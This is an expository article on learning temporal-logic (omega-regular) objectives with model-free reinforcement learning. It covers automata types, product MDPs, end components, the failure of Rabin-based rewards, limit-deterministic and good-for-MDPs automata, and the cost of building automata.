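# Omega-regular objectives in model-free reinforcement learning: which temporal-logic specifications can be learned, and with what guarantees

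## The learning problem: satisfying a temporal specification in an unknown environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns good behaviour by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after every action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The right reward is sometimes obvious, as with points in a game, but it is less obvious for a robot that should stay out of the stairwell and keep returning to its charger for as long as it runs. Such requirements concern a whole infinite behaviour, and computer scientists who verify programs have had a precise language for them since the 1970s. An omega-regular objective is a requirement of this kind, defined as a set of infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. The agent should satisfy it with the highest possible probability, without knowing the probabilities that govern its environment.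 Since standard learning algorithms work on rewards, someone must first translate the objective into rewards, and can make mistakes in doing so.

### Environments, runs and policies

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set $S$ of states, an initial state $s_0$, a finite set $A$ of actions and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, a probability distribution $P(s,a,\cdot)$ over the next state. This distribution does not depend on how the agent reached $s$. A labelling function $L$ attaches to each state the basic facts (atomic propositions) that hold in it, such as "at the charger". Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call specifications over labels abstract, because they make sense in any environment with the same labels, whatever its states and actions.

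A run is an infinite sequence $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \ldots$ of states and actions. Its label sequence is $L(s_0)L(s_1)\ldots$, and a specification is the set of label sequences that count as good. A policy picks the next action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. It is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. Finite-memory policies lie between memoryless and fully general ones. Their choice depends on the current state and the state of a finite automaton that is updated along the run.

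Under a fixed policy only chance remains. The probability that a run begins with a given finite history is the product of the probabilities of all the choices and transitions in that history, and these products determine the probability of every omega-regular set of infinite runs. So each policy $\pi$ has a satisfaction probability for a specification $\varphi$:

$$\mathrm{PSat}^{\varphi}(\pi) = \Pr{}^{\pi}\{\, r : L(r) \in \varphi \,\}.$$

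This is the quantity to maximise.

A small MDP, Environment A, will serve as the test case throughout. The agent's only choice is in the initial state, which has no label. The action "steady" leads to a loop of two states, the first unlabeled and the second labeled $g$, so $g$ holds at every second step. The action "risky" leads with probability 0.6 to an absorbing state labeled $g$ and with probability 0.4 to an absorbing state without a label. For the specification "$g$ infinitely often", "steady" has satisfaction probability 1, "risky" has 0.6, and a policy that mixes the two has a probability in between.

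It makes no difference that $g$ occurs twice as often on the lucky branch of "risky". *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a more extreme version of the same comparison. Under an omega-regular objective, a policy that guarantees a good event every ten steps is better than one that has a 0.5 probability of failing altogether and otherwise produces a good event at every step.

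### Specifications in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for program verification, is the most common way to write such specifications. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "not", "or" and two temporal operators. The formula $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next") holds of a sequence if $\varphi$ holds at the next position. The formula $\psi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ ("until") holds if $\varphi$ holds at some position and $\psi$ holds at every position before it. Two abbreviations are especially common in practice. $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ ("finally", or eventually) stands for $\mathit{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ ("globally", or always) stands for $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$.

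| Formula | In words | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{G}\neg b$ | $b$ never happens | safety |
| $\mathsf{F}g$ | $g$ happens at least once | reachability |
| $\mathsf{GF}g$ | $g$ happens again and again, without end | recurrence |
| $\mathsf{FG}g$ | from some moment on, $g$ holds forever | persistence |
| $\mathsf{G}(r \to \mathsf{F}a)$ | an answer $a$ follows every request $r$, sooner or later | response |

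The order of $\mathsf{G}$ and $\mathsf{F}$ matters. In Environment A, "steady" satisfies $\mathsf{GF}g$ with probability 1 but $\mathsf{FG}g$ with probability 0, because $g$ fails at every second step. "Risky" satisfies each formula with probability 0.6. An agent should therefore choose "risky" if its specification is $\mathsf{FG}g$ and "steady" if it is $\mathsf{GF}g$.

Formulas can be combined freely, and Hahn and colleagues give $(\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{goal}) \wedge (\mathsf{G}\neg\mathit{trap})$ as a typical requirement, meaning that the agent must eventually stay in the goal region forever and never touch the trap. Formulas also differ in whether a finite part of a run can decide them. A single $b$ refutes $\mathsf{G}\neg b$ and a single $g$ establishes $\mathsf{F}g$, but no finite part of a run decides $\mathsf{GF}g$. This difference matters a great deal for learning guarantees.

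### Automata on infinite words

A finite automaton that reads an infinite word monitors the formula step by step. It has a finite set $Q$ of states, an initial state $q_0$ and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and each set of labels. An ordinary automaton accepts a finite word if it is in an accepting state after reading the last letter. An infinite word has no last letter, so acceptance depends on which transitions the automaton takes infinitely often.

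The simplest condition is the Büchi condition. It singles out a set $F$ of accepting transitions, and a run is accepting if it takes at least one of them infinitely often. A Rabin condition consists of several pairs $(B_i, G_i)$ of sets of transitions. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it takes transitions from $B_i$ only finitely often and some transition from $G_i$ infinitely often. A parity condition attaches a whole number, the priority, to each transition or state, and looks at the highest priority that recurs forever. Under the convention in Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, the run is accepting if that number is even. (Some authors use odd numbers instead, and nothing depends on it.)

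An automaton with one state and two loops can illustrate Büchi, Rabin and parity acceptance. It takes one loop when $g$ holds and the other when $g$ fails. If the $g$ loop is the only accepting transition, this is a Büchi automaton for $\mathsf{GF}g$. With a Rabin pair that has the other loop as $B$ and the $g$ loop as $G$, it is an automaton for $\mathsf{FG}g$. A parity condition can express either specification. Assigning priority 2 to the $g$ loop and 1 to the other gives $\mathsf{GF}g$, and changing the 2 to a 0 gives $\mathsf{FG}g$.

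A set of infinite words is omega-regular if some Büchi automaton accepts it. Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular set, but the converse fails. Pierre Wolper's classic counterexample from 1983 is "$p$ holds at every even moment", with no condition on the odd moments. An automaton can recognise this property with one state for even moments, one for odd moments, and a trap that it enters if $p$ fails at an even moment. No LTL formula expresses the property, as *A Short Note on Infinite Union/Intersection of Omega Regular Languages* (2016) recalls. For example, $p \wedge \mathsf{G}(p \to \mathsf{XX}p)$ is too strict, because if $p$ also holds at moment 1, the formula requires it at moments 3, 5 and so on. LTL defines exactly the omega-star-free languages, which *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) characterises by the absence of counting. Roughly, this means that LTL cannot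 track a position modulo two or any other number.

A deterministic automaton has at most one next state for each input. A nondeterministic one may have several, and it accepts a word if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance. Deterministic Rabin automata, deterministic parity automata and nondeterministic Büchi automata can each recognize every omega-regular language, but no deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes $\mathsf{FG}g$. Learning algorithms use limit-deterministic and good-for-MDPs automata as compromises, which the next section covers. A deterministic Büchi automaton is enough for this section.

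### The product of environment and automaton

An example is the specification "never $b$, and $g$ infinitely often", written $\mathsf{G}\neg b \wedge \mathsf{GF}g$ in LTL. Its automaton has two states, $q_{\mathrm{ok}}$ and $q_{\mathrm{bad}}$. It starts in $q_{\mathrm{ok}}$ and stays there as long as it reads no $b$. At the first $b$ it moves to $q_{\mathrm{bad}}$ and remains there forever. The only accepting transitions are those from $q_{\mathrm{ok}}$ to itself that read a $g$.

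Environment A has no label $b$, so this example uses the patrol robot instead. The robot moves between three places: a hall with no label, a charger labelled $g$, and a stairwell labelled $b$. From the hall, the action "fast" takes it to the charger with probability 0.9 and to the stairwell with probability 0.1. The action "careful" takes it to the charger with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it in the hall. From the charger or the stairwell, the robot can only return to the hall.

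The product MDP runs the robot and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of a place and an automaton state. Let $\delta$ be the automaton's transition function. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, the automaton moves from $q$ to $\delta(q,L(s))$, so the product has the transition probabilities

$$P^{\times}\Big((s,q),\,a,\,\big(s',\delta(q,L(s))\big)\Big) = P(s,a,s').$$

All other product transitions have probability 0. The automaton reads the label of the state that the robot is leaving. A product transition is accepting if its automaton part is.

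In the example, this gives six states. The hall appears twice, as (hall, $q_{\mathrm{ok}}$) and (hall, $q_{\mathrm{bad}}$), because a robot in the hall can still satisfy the specification only if it has never entered the stairwell. The only accepting transitions are those from (charger, $q_{\mathrm{ok}}$). Every transition from (stairwell, $q_{\mathrm{ok}}$) takes the robot into the $q_{\mathrm{bad}}$ copy of the building, which it can never leave.

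The product puts the relevant part of the history into the state. An agent that must visit a room on its left and a room on its right, both infinitely often, cannot succeed with a deterministic memoryless policy, because it would always turn the same way in the middle. In the product, the automaton state records which room is due next, so the agent can turn towards it. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) state in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that, in general, optimal policies on the product need neither memory nor randomisation, and that each corresponds to a finite-memory policy in the original environment with the same satisfaction probability. The agent therefore has to search only finitely many policies.

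### End components

Finding the best policy on the product depends on where a run can end up. An end component is a set of states, each with a set of permitted actions, such that the permitted actions never lead out of the set and make every state in it reachable from every other. In the robot's product MDP, (hall, $q_{\mathrm{ok}}$) and (charger, $q_{\mathrm{ok}}$) form an end component if "careful" is the only permitted action in the hall. They do not if "fast" is also permitted, because it has a 0.1 chance of leading to the stairs. The three $q_{\mathrm{bad}}$ states form another end component, with every action permitted.

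Luca de Alfaro proved in 1997 what Belly and colleagues call the fundamental theorem of end components. From any state of an end component, some policy stays inside the component forever and, with probability 1, takes exactly its state-action pairs infinitely often. Conversely, under any policy, the states and actions that recur infinitely often in a run form an end component with probability 1. This is because if the agent takes an action infinitely often in some state, every next state with positive probability also occurs infinitely often, with probability 1, so the recurring actions cannot lead outside the recurring states.

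Call an end component accepting if it contains an accepting transition, as Kazemi and colleagues do for Büchi automata. (Hahn and colleagues use a stricter wording, under which every run that dwells in the component must accept.) The best satisfaction probability then equals the best probability of reaching an accepting end component and staying there:

- It is at least that large. Once the agent is in an accepting end component, it can choose among the permitted actions at random. It then uses all of them infinitely often, and takes the accepting transition infinitely often, with probability 1.
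- It is no larger. A run that satisfies the specification takes some accepting transition infinitely often. With probability 1 its recurring part is an end component, and that component contains the transition, so it is accepting and the run has reached it.

The objective about infinite behaviour is now one about reaching a set of states. In Environment A the automaton for $\mathsf{GF}g$ has a single state, so the product is the same as the environment. The two-state loop and the lucky state of "risky" are accepting end components, and the dead end is a non-accepting end component. "Steady" reaches an accepting end component with probability 1 and "risky" with probability 0.6.

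With the probabilities in hand, the rest is routine. A graph search finds the accepting end components. It only needs to know which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. The optimal value $V(s)$, the best probability of reaching one of them from $s$, is 1 in the components themselves and elsewhere obeys

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

For the dead end of Environment A, however, this equation reads $V(d) = V(d)$, which any number solves. The true value is the smallest solution, which can be found by starting all the unknown values at 0 and applying the equation repeatedly. If they start at 1 instead, the dead end stays at 1 and "risky" gets a value of 1 rather than 0.6. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, solve this by collapsing each maximal end component (one that no larger end component contains) into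 a single state, so that a wrong value cannot persist by being passed around a cycle. They also argue that optimal reachability is the core task for every omega-regular specification, since the set of states from which the agent can win with probability 1 depends only on the graph.

### Learning without the probabilities

A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities $P$. In the setting that Alur and colleagues formalise, it knows the states, the actions and the initial state, and it has access to a simulator, which may be the real robot. The simulator's "reset" function returns to the initial state, and its "step" function takes an action and returns a next state drawn from the unknown distribution. The agent also sees the labels and knows the specification, so it can run the product without knowing $P$ by updating the automaton state after every step.

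The agent still cannot do the textbook computation, because both steps depend on $P$. The value equation contains $P$ explicitly, and the graph search depends on which probabilities are exactly zero, which no finite number of samples can establish. Suppose that "careful" lands the robot in the stairwell with probability one in a million. The end component in the hall and at the charger then no longer exists. Every action in the hall carries some risk, and the robot must pass through the hall infinitely often, so it will eventually touch the stairs with probability 1. The best satisfaction probability drops from 1 to 0. Yet an agent that tries "careful" 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing a slip.

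There are two broad ways to proceed from samples. A model-based learner counts transitions, estimates $P$ from the counts and runs the standard computation on the estimate. A model-free learner never builds such an estimate. It stores, in the definition that *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses, only a fixed number of values for each state-action pair, however many transitions that pair may have. Model-free methods save memory, and Kazemi and colleagues point to their record of scaling to large problems. What they need is a reward after each step, and a rule for adding up rewards over an infinite run. There are two common rules. For rewards $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ the discounted reward with discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 is

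$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\Big],$$

so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. The average reward is the long-run reward per step,

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\Big],$$

which gives early rewards no privilege. Discounting suits episodic tasks, where the agent starts afresh at intervals. Kazemi and colleagues argue for the average in continuing tasks, where it lives through one uninterrupted run.

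The best-known model-free algorithm is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 for discounted rewards. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that the agent can still collect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

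Each update replaces the table entry with a weighted average of the old estimate and a new, noisy one, with the step size $\alpha$ as the weight on the new estimate. Suppose Environment A gives a reward of 1 for each arrival in a state labelled $g$, all table entries start at 0, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The agent tries "risky" and reaches a state labelled $g$, so the entry for "risky" rises to 0.5. After a reset, it tries "risky" again and lands in the dead end, with reward 0, so the entry falls to 0.25. Over many trials with shrinking step sizes, the noise averages out, though the table never contains the number 0.6.

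A convergence theorem supports this. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, the table converges with probability 1 to the true optimal values in any finite MDP with discounted, bounded rewards if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the step sizes for each pair have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. In Environment A, these repeated visits require resets, because the agent cannot otherwise return to its one decision. The discount factor also fixes the problem at the dead end, where the equation becomes $V(d) = \gamma V(d)$ and has 0 as its only solution.

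So the algorithm will find the action that earns the most reward. In Environment A, with a reward of 1 for every $g$, that is the wrong action. The expected discounted return is $0.6/(1-\gamma)$ for "risky" and $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ for "steady", or 6 and about 4.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$. "Risky" has the higher return for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, because $0.6\,(1+\gamma)$ always exceeds $\gamma$ in that range. It also has the higher average reward, 0.6 against 0.5.

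## Which automata a learner can use

In Environment A, rewarding the agent for every $g$ made it choose the wrong action. An alternative is to base the rewards on an automaton's acceptance condition, which defines success. This works only for some types of automaton, and the first type researchers tried was unsuitable.

### One reward function for each Rabin pair

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, started from deterministic Rabin automata, which were already standard in the verification of MDPs. They build the product of environment and automaton and define a separate reward function for each Rabin pair $(B_i, G_i)$. Their pairs consist of states rather than transitions:

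$$W_i(s) = \begin{cases} w_G > 0 & \text{if } s \in G_i,\\ w_B < 0 & \text{if } s \in B_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For each pair, the agent learns a policy that maximises the discounted reward. A graph search on the resulting Markov chains then shows which of these policies, if any, satisfies the specification with probability 1.

The method relies on a theorem that applies when some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. It states that, for at least one Rabin pair, every reward-optimal policy also does so if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty $w_B$ is harsh enough. For specifications that no policy can satisfy with probability 1, Sadigh and colleagues only conjectured that suitable weights would maximise the satisfaction probability. They tested the method on a robot in a 5 × 5 grid and on the traffic lights of two intersections. Both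 automata had a single Rabin pair, so neither experiment could test the claim that one of several pairs always suffices.

That claim is false. Hahn and colleagues refuted it with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in an unlabelled cell. The other cell in its row has the label $g_0$, the other cell in its column has the label $g_1$, and the cell diagonally opposite has the label $b$. In every cell the agent can rest, which leaves it where it is, or go. "Go" takes it to the other cell in the same row with probability $p$ and to the other cell in the same column with probability $1-p$. The specification is

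$$\varphi = (\mathsf{FG}g_0 \vee \mathsf{FG}g_1) \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg b.$$

A perfect policy is easy to find. The agent goes once, lands on $g_0$ or $g_1$, and rests there forever.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for $g_0$ and one for $g_1$. Under the rewards for the first pair, only resting on $g_0$ pays. If the agent lands on $g_1$ instead, every further step there costs it a penalty, so it does better to go again. That takes it back to the start with probability $1-p$ and into the forbidden cell with probability $p$. Its best probability $V_0$ of ending up on $g_0$ therefore satisfies

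$$V_0 = p + (1-p)^2\, V_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_0 = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

For the second pair the roles of row and column are reversed:

$$V_1 = (1-p) + p^2\, V_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_1 = \frac{1-p}{1-p^2} = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ both values are 2/3. An agent trained on either pair has a one in three chance of ending in the forbidden cell, although it could have avoided that cell altogether.

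A harsher penalty does not help. Suppose the forbidden cell also carries a penalty of $|w_B|$ per step, and let $p = 0.5$. Under the rewards for the first pair, the perfect policy averages $\tfrac12 w_G - \tfrac12 |w_B|$ per step in the long run, and the policy that leaves $g_1$ averages $\tfrac23 w_G - \tfrac13 |w_B|$. The second average is larger for any positive reward and any penalty, and the gap grows with the penalty.

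The error is in the appendix of Sadigh and colleagues' paper, where the proof relies on an unproved proposition that a policy succeeds with probability 1 only if a single pair accepts in every part of the environment where the run may settle. The grid is a counterexample because its perfect policy may settle in either of two places, and each needs a different pair. Hahn and colleagues also found a fault that arises even with one pair: the rewards depend on how often good transitions occur, as in Environment A. The translation into a reachability problem, described in the next section, removes that dependence.

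### Why no reward function on a Rabin automaton works

*An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) shows that combining the pairs in a more sophisticated reward function cannot work in general. The result covers every scheme in which the reward depends only on the automaton's current transition and on adjustable parameters, even if those parameters depend on the environment.

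A small example shows the difficulty. The specification $\mathsf{FG}a \vee \mathsf{FG}b$ has a deterministic Rabin automaton with a single state, if acceptance is defined on transitions. One pair forbids infinitely many steps without $a$, and the other forbids infinitely many steps without $b$. With only one state, the reward can depend only on the label, so let it be $r_a$ for a step with $a$ alone and $r_b$ for a step with $b$ alone. Now suppose that a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms:

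- In the first room it can see $a$ forever, or alternate between $a$ and $b$. Only the first option satisfies the specification, so $r_a$ must exceed $(r_a + r_b)/2$, which means $r_a > r_b$.
- In the second room it can see $b$ forever, or alternate. Here $r_b$ must exceed $(r_a + r_b)/2$, which means $r_b > r_a$.

No pair of numbers meets both requirements. The calculation uses average reward, but discounting leads to the same two inequalities. Adjusting the parameters to the environment cannot help either, because both rooms are in the same environment.

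Hahn and colleagues give a general reason, based on their requirement that rewards rank policies as the satisfaction probability does, up to an arbitrarily small error. Reversing the signs of such rewards would give rewards for the specification's complement, the set of runs that violate it. Under discounted or average reward, some optimal policy on the product is always deterministic and memoryless. Such rewards can therefore exist only if the specification and its complement both have optimal policies of this kind on the product.

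Rabin conditions meet only half of this requirement. A run violates $\mathsf{FG}a \vee \mathsf{FG}b$ only if $a$ and $b$ each fail infinitely often. Suppose the agent is in a corridor where both labels hold, with a room on its left where only $a$ holds and a room on its right where only $b$ holds. To violate the condition, the agent must keep visiting both rooms. As in the earlier two-room example, this requires memory, which the one-state automaton does not provide.

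The table gives their results for deterministic automata. A Streett condition is the complement of a Rabin condition, so it has the opposite defect.

| Acceptance condition | Memoryless optimum for the specification | Memoryless optimum for the complement | Faithful rewards without extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | yes | yes | yes |
| Parity | yes | yes | yes |
| Rabin | yes | no | no |
| Streett | no | yes | no |

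The general proof assumes that a policy that randomises between two reward-optimal policies at every step is also reward-optimal. This is true for discounted reward but can fail for average reward. If an agent earns 1 for staying in either of two states and 0 for switching, then always heading for the first state and always heading for the second both average 1, but choosing between them with equal probability at every step averages 0.5. The two-room example does not depend on this assumption.

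Despite this result, a learner can still use deterministic automata if the specification is restricted or the automaton is given more memory. A single Rabin pair is a parity condition with three priorities, and *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) turns it into discounted rewards. With more memory, a deterministic parity automaton for $\mathsf{FG}a \vee \mathsf{FG}b$ has two states instead of one, so the change from $a$ to $b$ can have its own reward. In general, though, going from Rabin to parity can multiply the number of states by a factorial. Most later work has instead kept the simple Büchi condition and accepted some nondeterminism. For example, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) cites the impossibility result as a reason to prefer limit-deterministic Büchi automata.

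### Choices that depend on the future

A nondeterministic automaton accepts a word if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance, but a learning agent must make those choices as it goes along. In the product, each action is a pair $(a, q')$ of an environment action and the next automaton state.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two probabilities. The semantic satisfaction probability is the probability that the label sequence belongs to the automaton's language. The syntactic satisfaction probability is the probability that the run of the product takes accepting transitions infinitely often when the policy makes the automaton's choices. The syntactic probability never exceeds the semantic one, because an accepting run proves that the label sequence is in the language. It can be lower,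 because the policy may make choices that produce a rejecting run even when the label sequence is in the language.

The syntactic probability can be 0 even when the semantic probability is 1. Their example is an automaton that accepts every sequence of $a$s and $b$s, but in which each transition guesses the next letter, and a wrong guess leaves the automaton with no transition to take. Every word still has an accepting run, the one in which all the guesses are right, so the semantic probability is 1. But if the environment produces $a$ and $b$ by tossing a fair coin, the first $n$ guesses are all right with probability $2^{-n}$, so the syntactic probability is 0. An agent that trains on this product never finds anything worth learning, even though it cannot fail the specification.

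### Limit-deterministic Büchi automata

Full determinism is more than the agent needs. Moshe Vardi observed as early as 1985 that a limited form of nondeterminism is acceptable in the verification of probabilistic systems. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) has a set of states $Q$ that splits into two disjoint parts, an initial part $Q_i$ and a final part $Q_f$, such that

- every accepting transition starts and ends in $Q_f$;
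- each state in $Q_f$ has at most one next state for each letter;
- every transition from a state in $Q_f$ leads to a state in $Q_f$.

A run can therefore enter the final part only once, and has no choices left afterwards. LDBAs can still recognise every omega-regular language.

For $\mathsf{FG}a \vee \mathsf{FG}b$, three states are enough. The initial part has one state, $w$ ("waiting"), which loops on every letter. The final part has two, $c_a$ and $c_b$. State $c_a$ has an accepting loop for every letter that contains $a$ and no other transition, so the run fails as soon as $a$ does not hold. State $c_b$ does the same for $b$. Jumps lead from $w$ to $c_a$ and from $w$ to $c_b$. A word has an accepting run exactly if, from some point on, $a$ always holds or $b$ always holds, because the run can jump at that point.

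Kazemi and colleagues treat such jumps as additional actions, called $\epsilon$ actions. While the automaton is in $w$, the agent has its ordinary actions plus "commit to $a$" and "commit to $b$". Committing changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. The learning algorithm does not need to treat these actions specially, and the agent learns when to commit the same way it learns where to move.

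The Rabin rewards could not offer this in the four-cell grid. The grid's specification needs the same automaton with $g_0$ and $g_1$ in place of $a$ and $b$, and without the transitions that read the forbidden label. The agent goes once, looks where it has landed, commits to the label it finds there and rests, which satisfies the specification with probability 1. Sadigh and colleagues had to fix the Rabin pair before the run began, but with an LDBA the agent chooses after seeing the outcome of the random move. If it instead commits to $g_0$ while it is still in the starting cell, the next letter contains no $g_0$ and the run fails permanently.

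*Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, 2016) gave a direct construction for any LTL formula. The jump fixes a guess about which subformulas of the form $\mathsf{G}\psi$ will eventually hold, and the deterministic part then checks the guess and uses it to decide acceptance. For $\mathsf{FG}a \vee \mathsf{FG}b$, these subformulas are $\mathsf{G}a$ and $\mathsf{G}b$. An older method starts from a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. The new automaton's initial part tracks the set of all states the original automaton could be in, and the jump selects a subset of them to follow from then on.

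Limit-determinism alone does not guarantee that the agent can resolve the automaton's nondeterministic choices well. For example, suppose an automaton guesses the second letter when it reads the first, fails if the guess is wrong, and otherwise accepts whatever follows. This automaton is an LDBA and accepts every sequence of $a$s and $b$s, but if a fair coin picks each letter, the agent succeeds with probability only 0.5. Sickert and Křetínský point out in *MoChiBA* that only a special subclass of LDBAs can replace Rabin automata when the exact probability matters. Hahn and colleagues call these automata suitable, and the usual constructions produce them.

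### Good-for-MDPs automata

Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, its best syntactic satisfaction probability equals the best semantic one. They defined this property separately because it is what makes an LDBA suitable but does not depend on the LDBA's two-part structure. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) describes the same idea as a game in which a player picks actions and automaton transitions, and nature draws the next state at random.

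The automaton for $\mathsf{FG}a \vee \mathsf{FG}b$ has this property because the agent can wait before committing to $a$ or $b$. Under a finite-memory policy, a run settles with probability 1 in an end component, after which chance no longer affects which labels recur. If every state in the component has the label $a$, the agent can then commit to $a$. The wait does not affect acceptance, which depends only on what happens infinitely often.

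Waiting is not safe against an opponent who reacts to the agent's choices. Suppose the opponent chooses the letters and plays $a$ until the agent commits to $a$, then switches to $b$ forever. The resulting word satisfies $\mathsf{FG}b$, but the automaton cannot undo its commitment to $a$. If the agent never commits, the opponent plays $a$ forever, and the run never reaches an accepting transition. Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced good-for-games automata for this harder setting in 2006. It must be possible to resolve the nondeterministic choices of such an automaton from the past alone and still accept every word in its language. Every good-for-games automaton is also good for MDPs, but the LDBA for $\mathsf{FG}a \vee \mathsf{FG}b$ shows that the converse fails. The weaker requirement is more useful for learning because it permits the Büchi condition for all omega-regular objectives,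 whereas good-for-games automata in general need a more complex condition such as parity.

### Simulation and slim automata

The definition covers every finite MDP, so nobody can check it case by case. Hahn and colleagues instead use simulation, which is defined by a game between two players, the spoiler and the duplicator, on automata $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$. In each round, the spoiler picks a letter and a transition of $\mathcal{B}$ on that letter, and the duplicator answers with a transition of $\mathcal{A}$ on the same letter. The duplicator wins if the run of $\mathcal{A}$ is accepting or the run of $\mathcal{B}$ is not. The automaton $\mathcal{A}$ simulates $\mathcal{B}$ if the duplicator has a winning strategy.

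If $\mathcal{B}$ is good for MDPs, and $\mathcal{A}$ accepts the same language and simulates $\mathcal{B}$, then $\mathcal{A}$ is also good for MDPs. The agent can control $\mathcal{A}$ by tracking an imaginary run of $\mathcal{B}$ under an optimal policy and choosing the transitions of $\mathcal{A}$ by the duplicator's strategy. Whenever the imaginary run is accepting, the run of $\mathcal{A}$ is accepting too.

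Ordinary simulation misses some cases because the spoiler can behave like the hostile opponent in the previous example. Hahn and colleagues therefore add a version where the spoiler must at some point declare that the run has entered an accepting end component and reveal some information about the transitions that will recur there. With enough of this information, the duplicator can choose the right commitment.

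They tested both versions on Büchi automata that the standard tool SPOT had built from 1,000 random LTL formulas without regard to MDPs. Of these, 315 were deterministic. Ordinary simulation showed that another 103 were good for MDPs, and the stronger version added 12. No simulation existed for 501, and the computation ran out of time for 69. These 570 automata may still be usable, because the method is incomplete. The nondeterministic automata that passed had about 15 states on average, compared with about 46 for the LDBAs from Owl, a specialised tool. A few very large automata seem to account for much of that difference. SPOT's automata were smaller in only about 24% of cases when compared with Owl's automata that allow nondeterminism in the initial part, and the average ratio of sizes was close to 1.

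The wider class also includes automata designed for learners. An LDBA built from a nondeterministic automaton may offer a jump to every non-empty subset of the states it is tracking, so five states give 31 options. A program with the full model can find the right jump by working backwards from success, but an agent at the start of training picks at random. If success requires $k$ correct choices, each among $m$ options, a random attempt succeeds with probability $m^{-k}$.

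A slim automaton offers at most two options at each step. Each of its states consists of two sets. The first contains the states the original automaton could be in, and the second contains those of them it could have reached through an accepting transition since the last reset. The deterministic option updates both sets and, if they become equal, counts the step as accepting and empties the second set. The other option replaces the first set with the updated second set and always counts the step as accepting. Slim automata are usually neither limit-deterministic nor good for games, but Hahn and colleagues use a simulation argument to prove that they are always good for MDPs.

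Besides the number of options, learning is affected by how cautious and forgiving the automaton is. An automaton is called cautious if it offers few opportunities for a wrong choice, and forgiving if the agent can correct a wrong choice later. One test used the specification that a count should eventually stay odd, while the count kept changing between odd and even for a long time. The usual LDBA had three states and let the agent commit at the first odd number, which was nearly always too early. The slim automaton had four states and required two odd numbers in a row. With the same settings, the agent learned an optimal policy reliably only with the slim automaton.

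Another test used a conjunction of five requirements of the form $\mathsf{FG}p_i$. The agent learned the optimal policy with the slim automaton, which had 275 states, but failed with the LDBA, which had 7. Hahn and colleagues built the small models in these tests to bring out each effect, so the results show that the choice of automaton can determine whether learning succeeds, but not how often this happens in practice.

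### The size of the automaton

The automaton must be built before learning can begin, and its size can grow very fast with the length of the formula. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives translations from LTL that are asymptotically optimal in the worst case. The size is singly exponential in the length of the formula for nondeterministic Büchi automata, and doubly exponential for deterministic Rabin automata and LDBAs. For comparison, $2^5$ is 32, while $2^{2^5}$ is more than four billion.

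No construction can avoid the second exponential if the automaton must be good for MDPs. Given such an automaton, the best satisfaction probability can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the product if the MDP is known. But this problem is known to require doubly exponential time for LTL specifications in the worst case, so constructing the automaton must take that long, as Hahn and colleagues point out. By the same argument, converting a nondeterministic Büchi automaton into one that is good for MDPs takes exponential time.

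Some formulas need much smaller automata than the worst case. Kini and Viswanathan's translation to limit-deterministic automata covers all of LTL and is efficient for a large fragment of it. Those who need a deterministic parity automaton can convert a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) into one. The conversion is singly exponential in the size of the LDBA, but Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017) show in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* that the full translation from LTL can remain doubly exponential.

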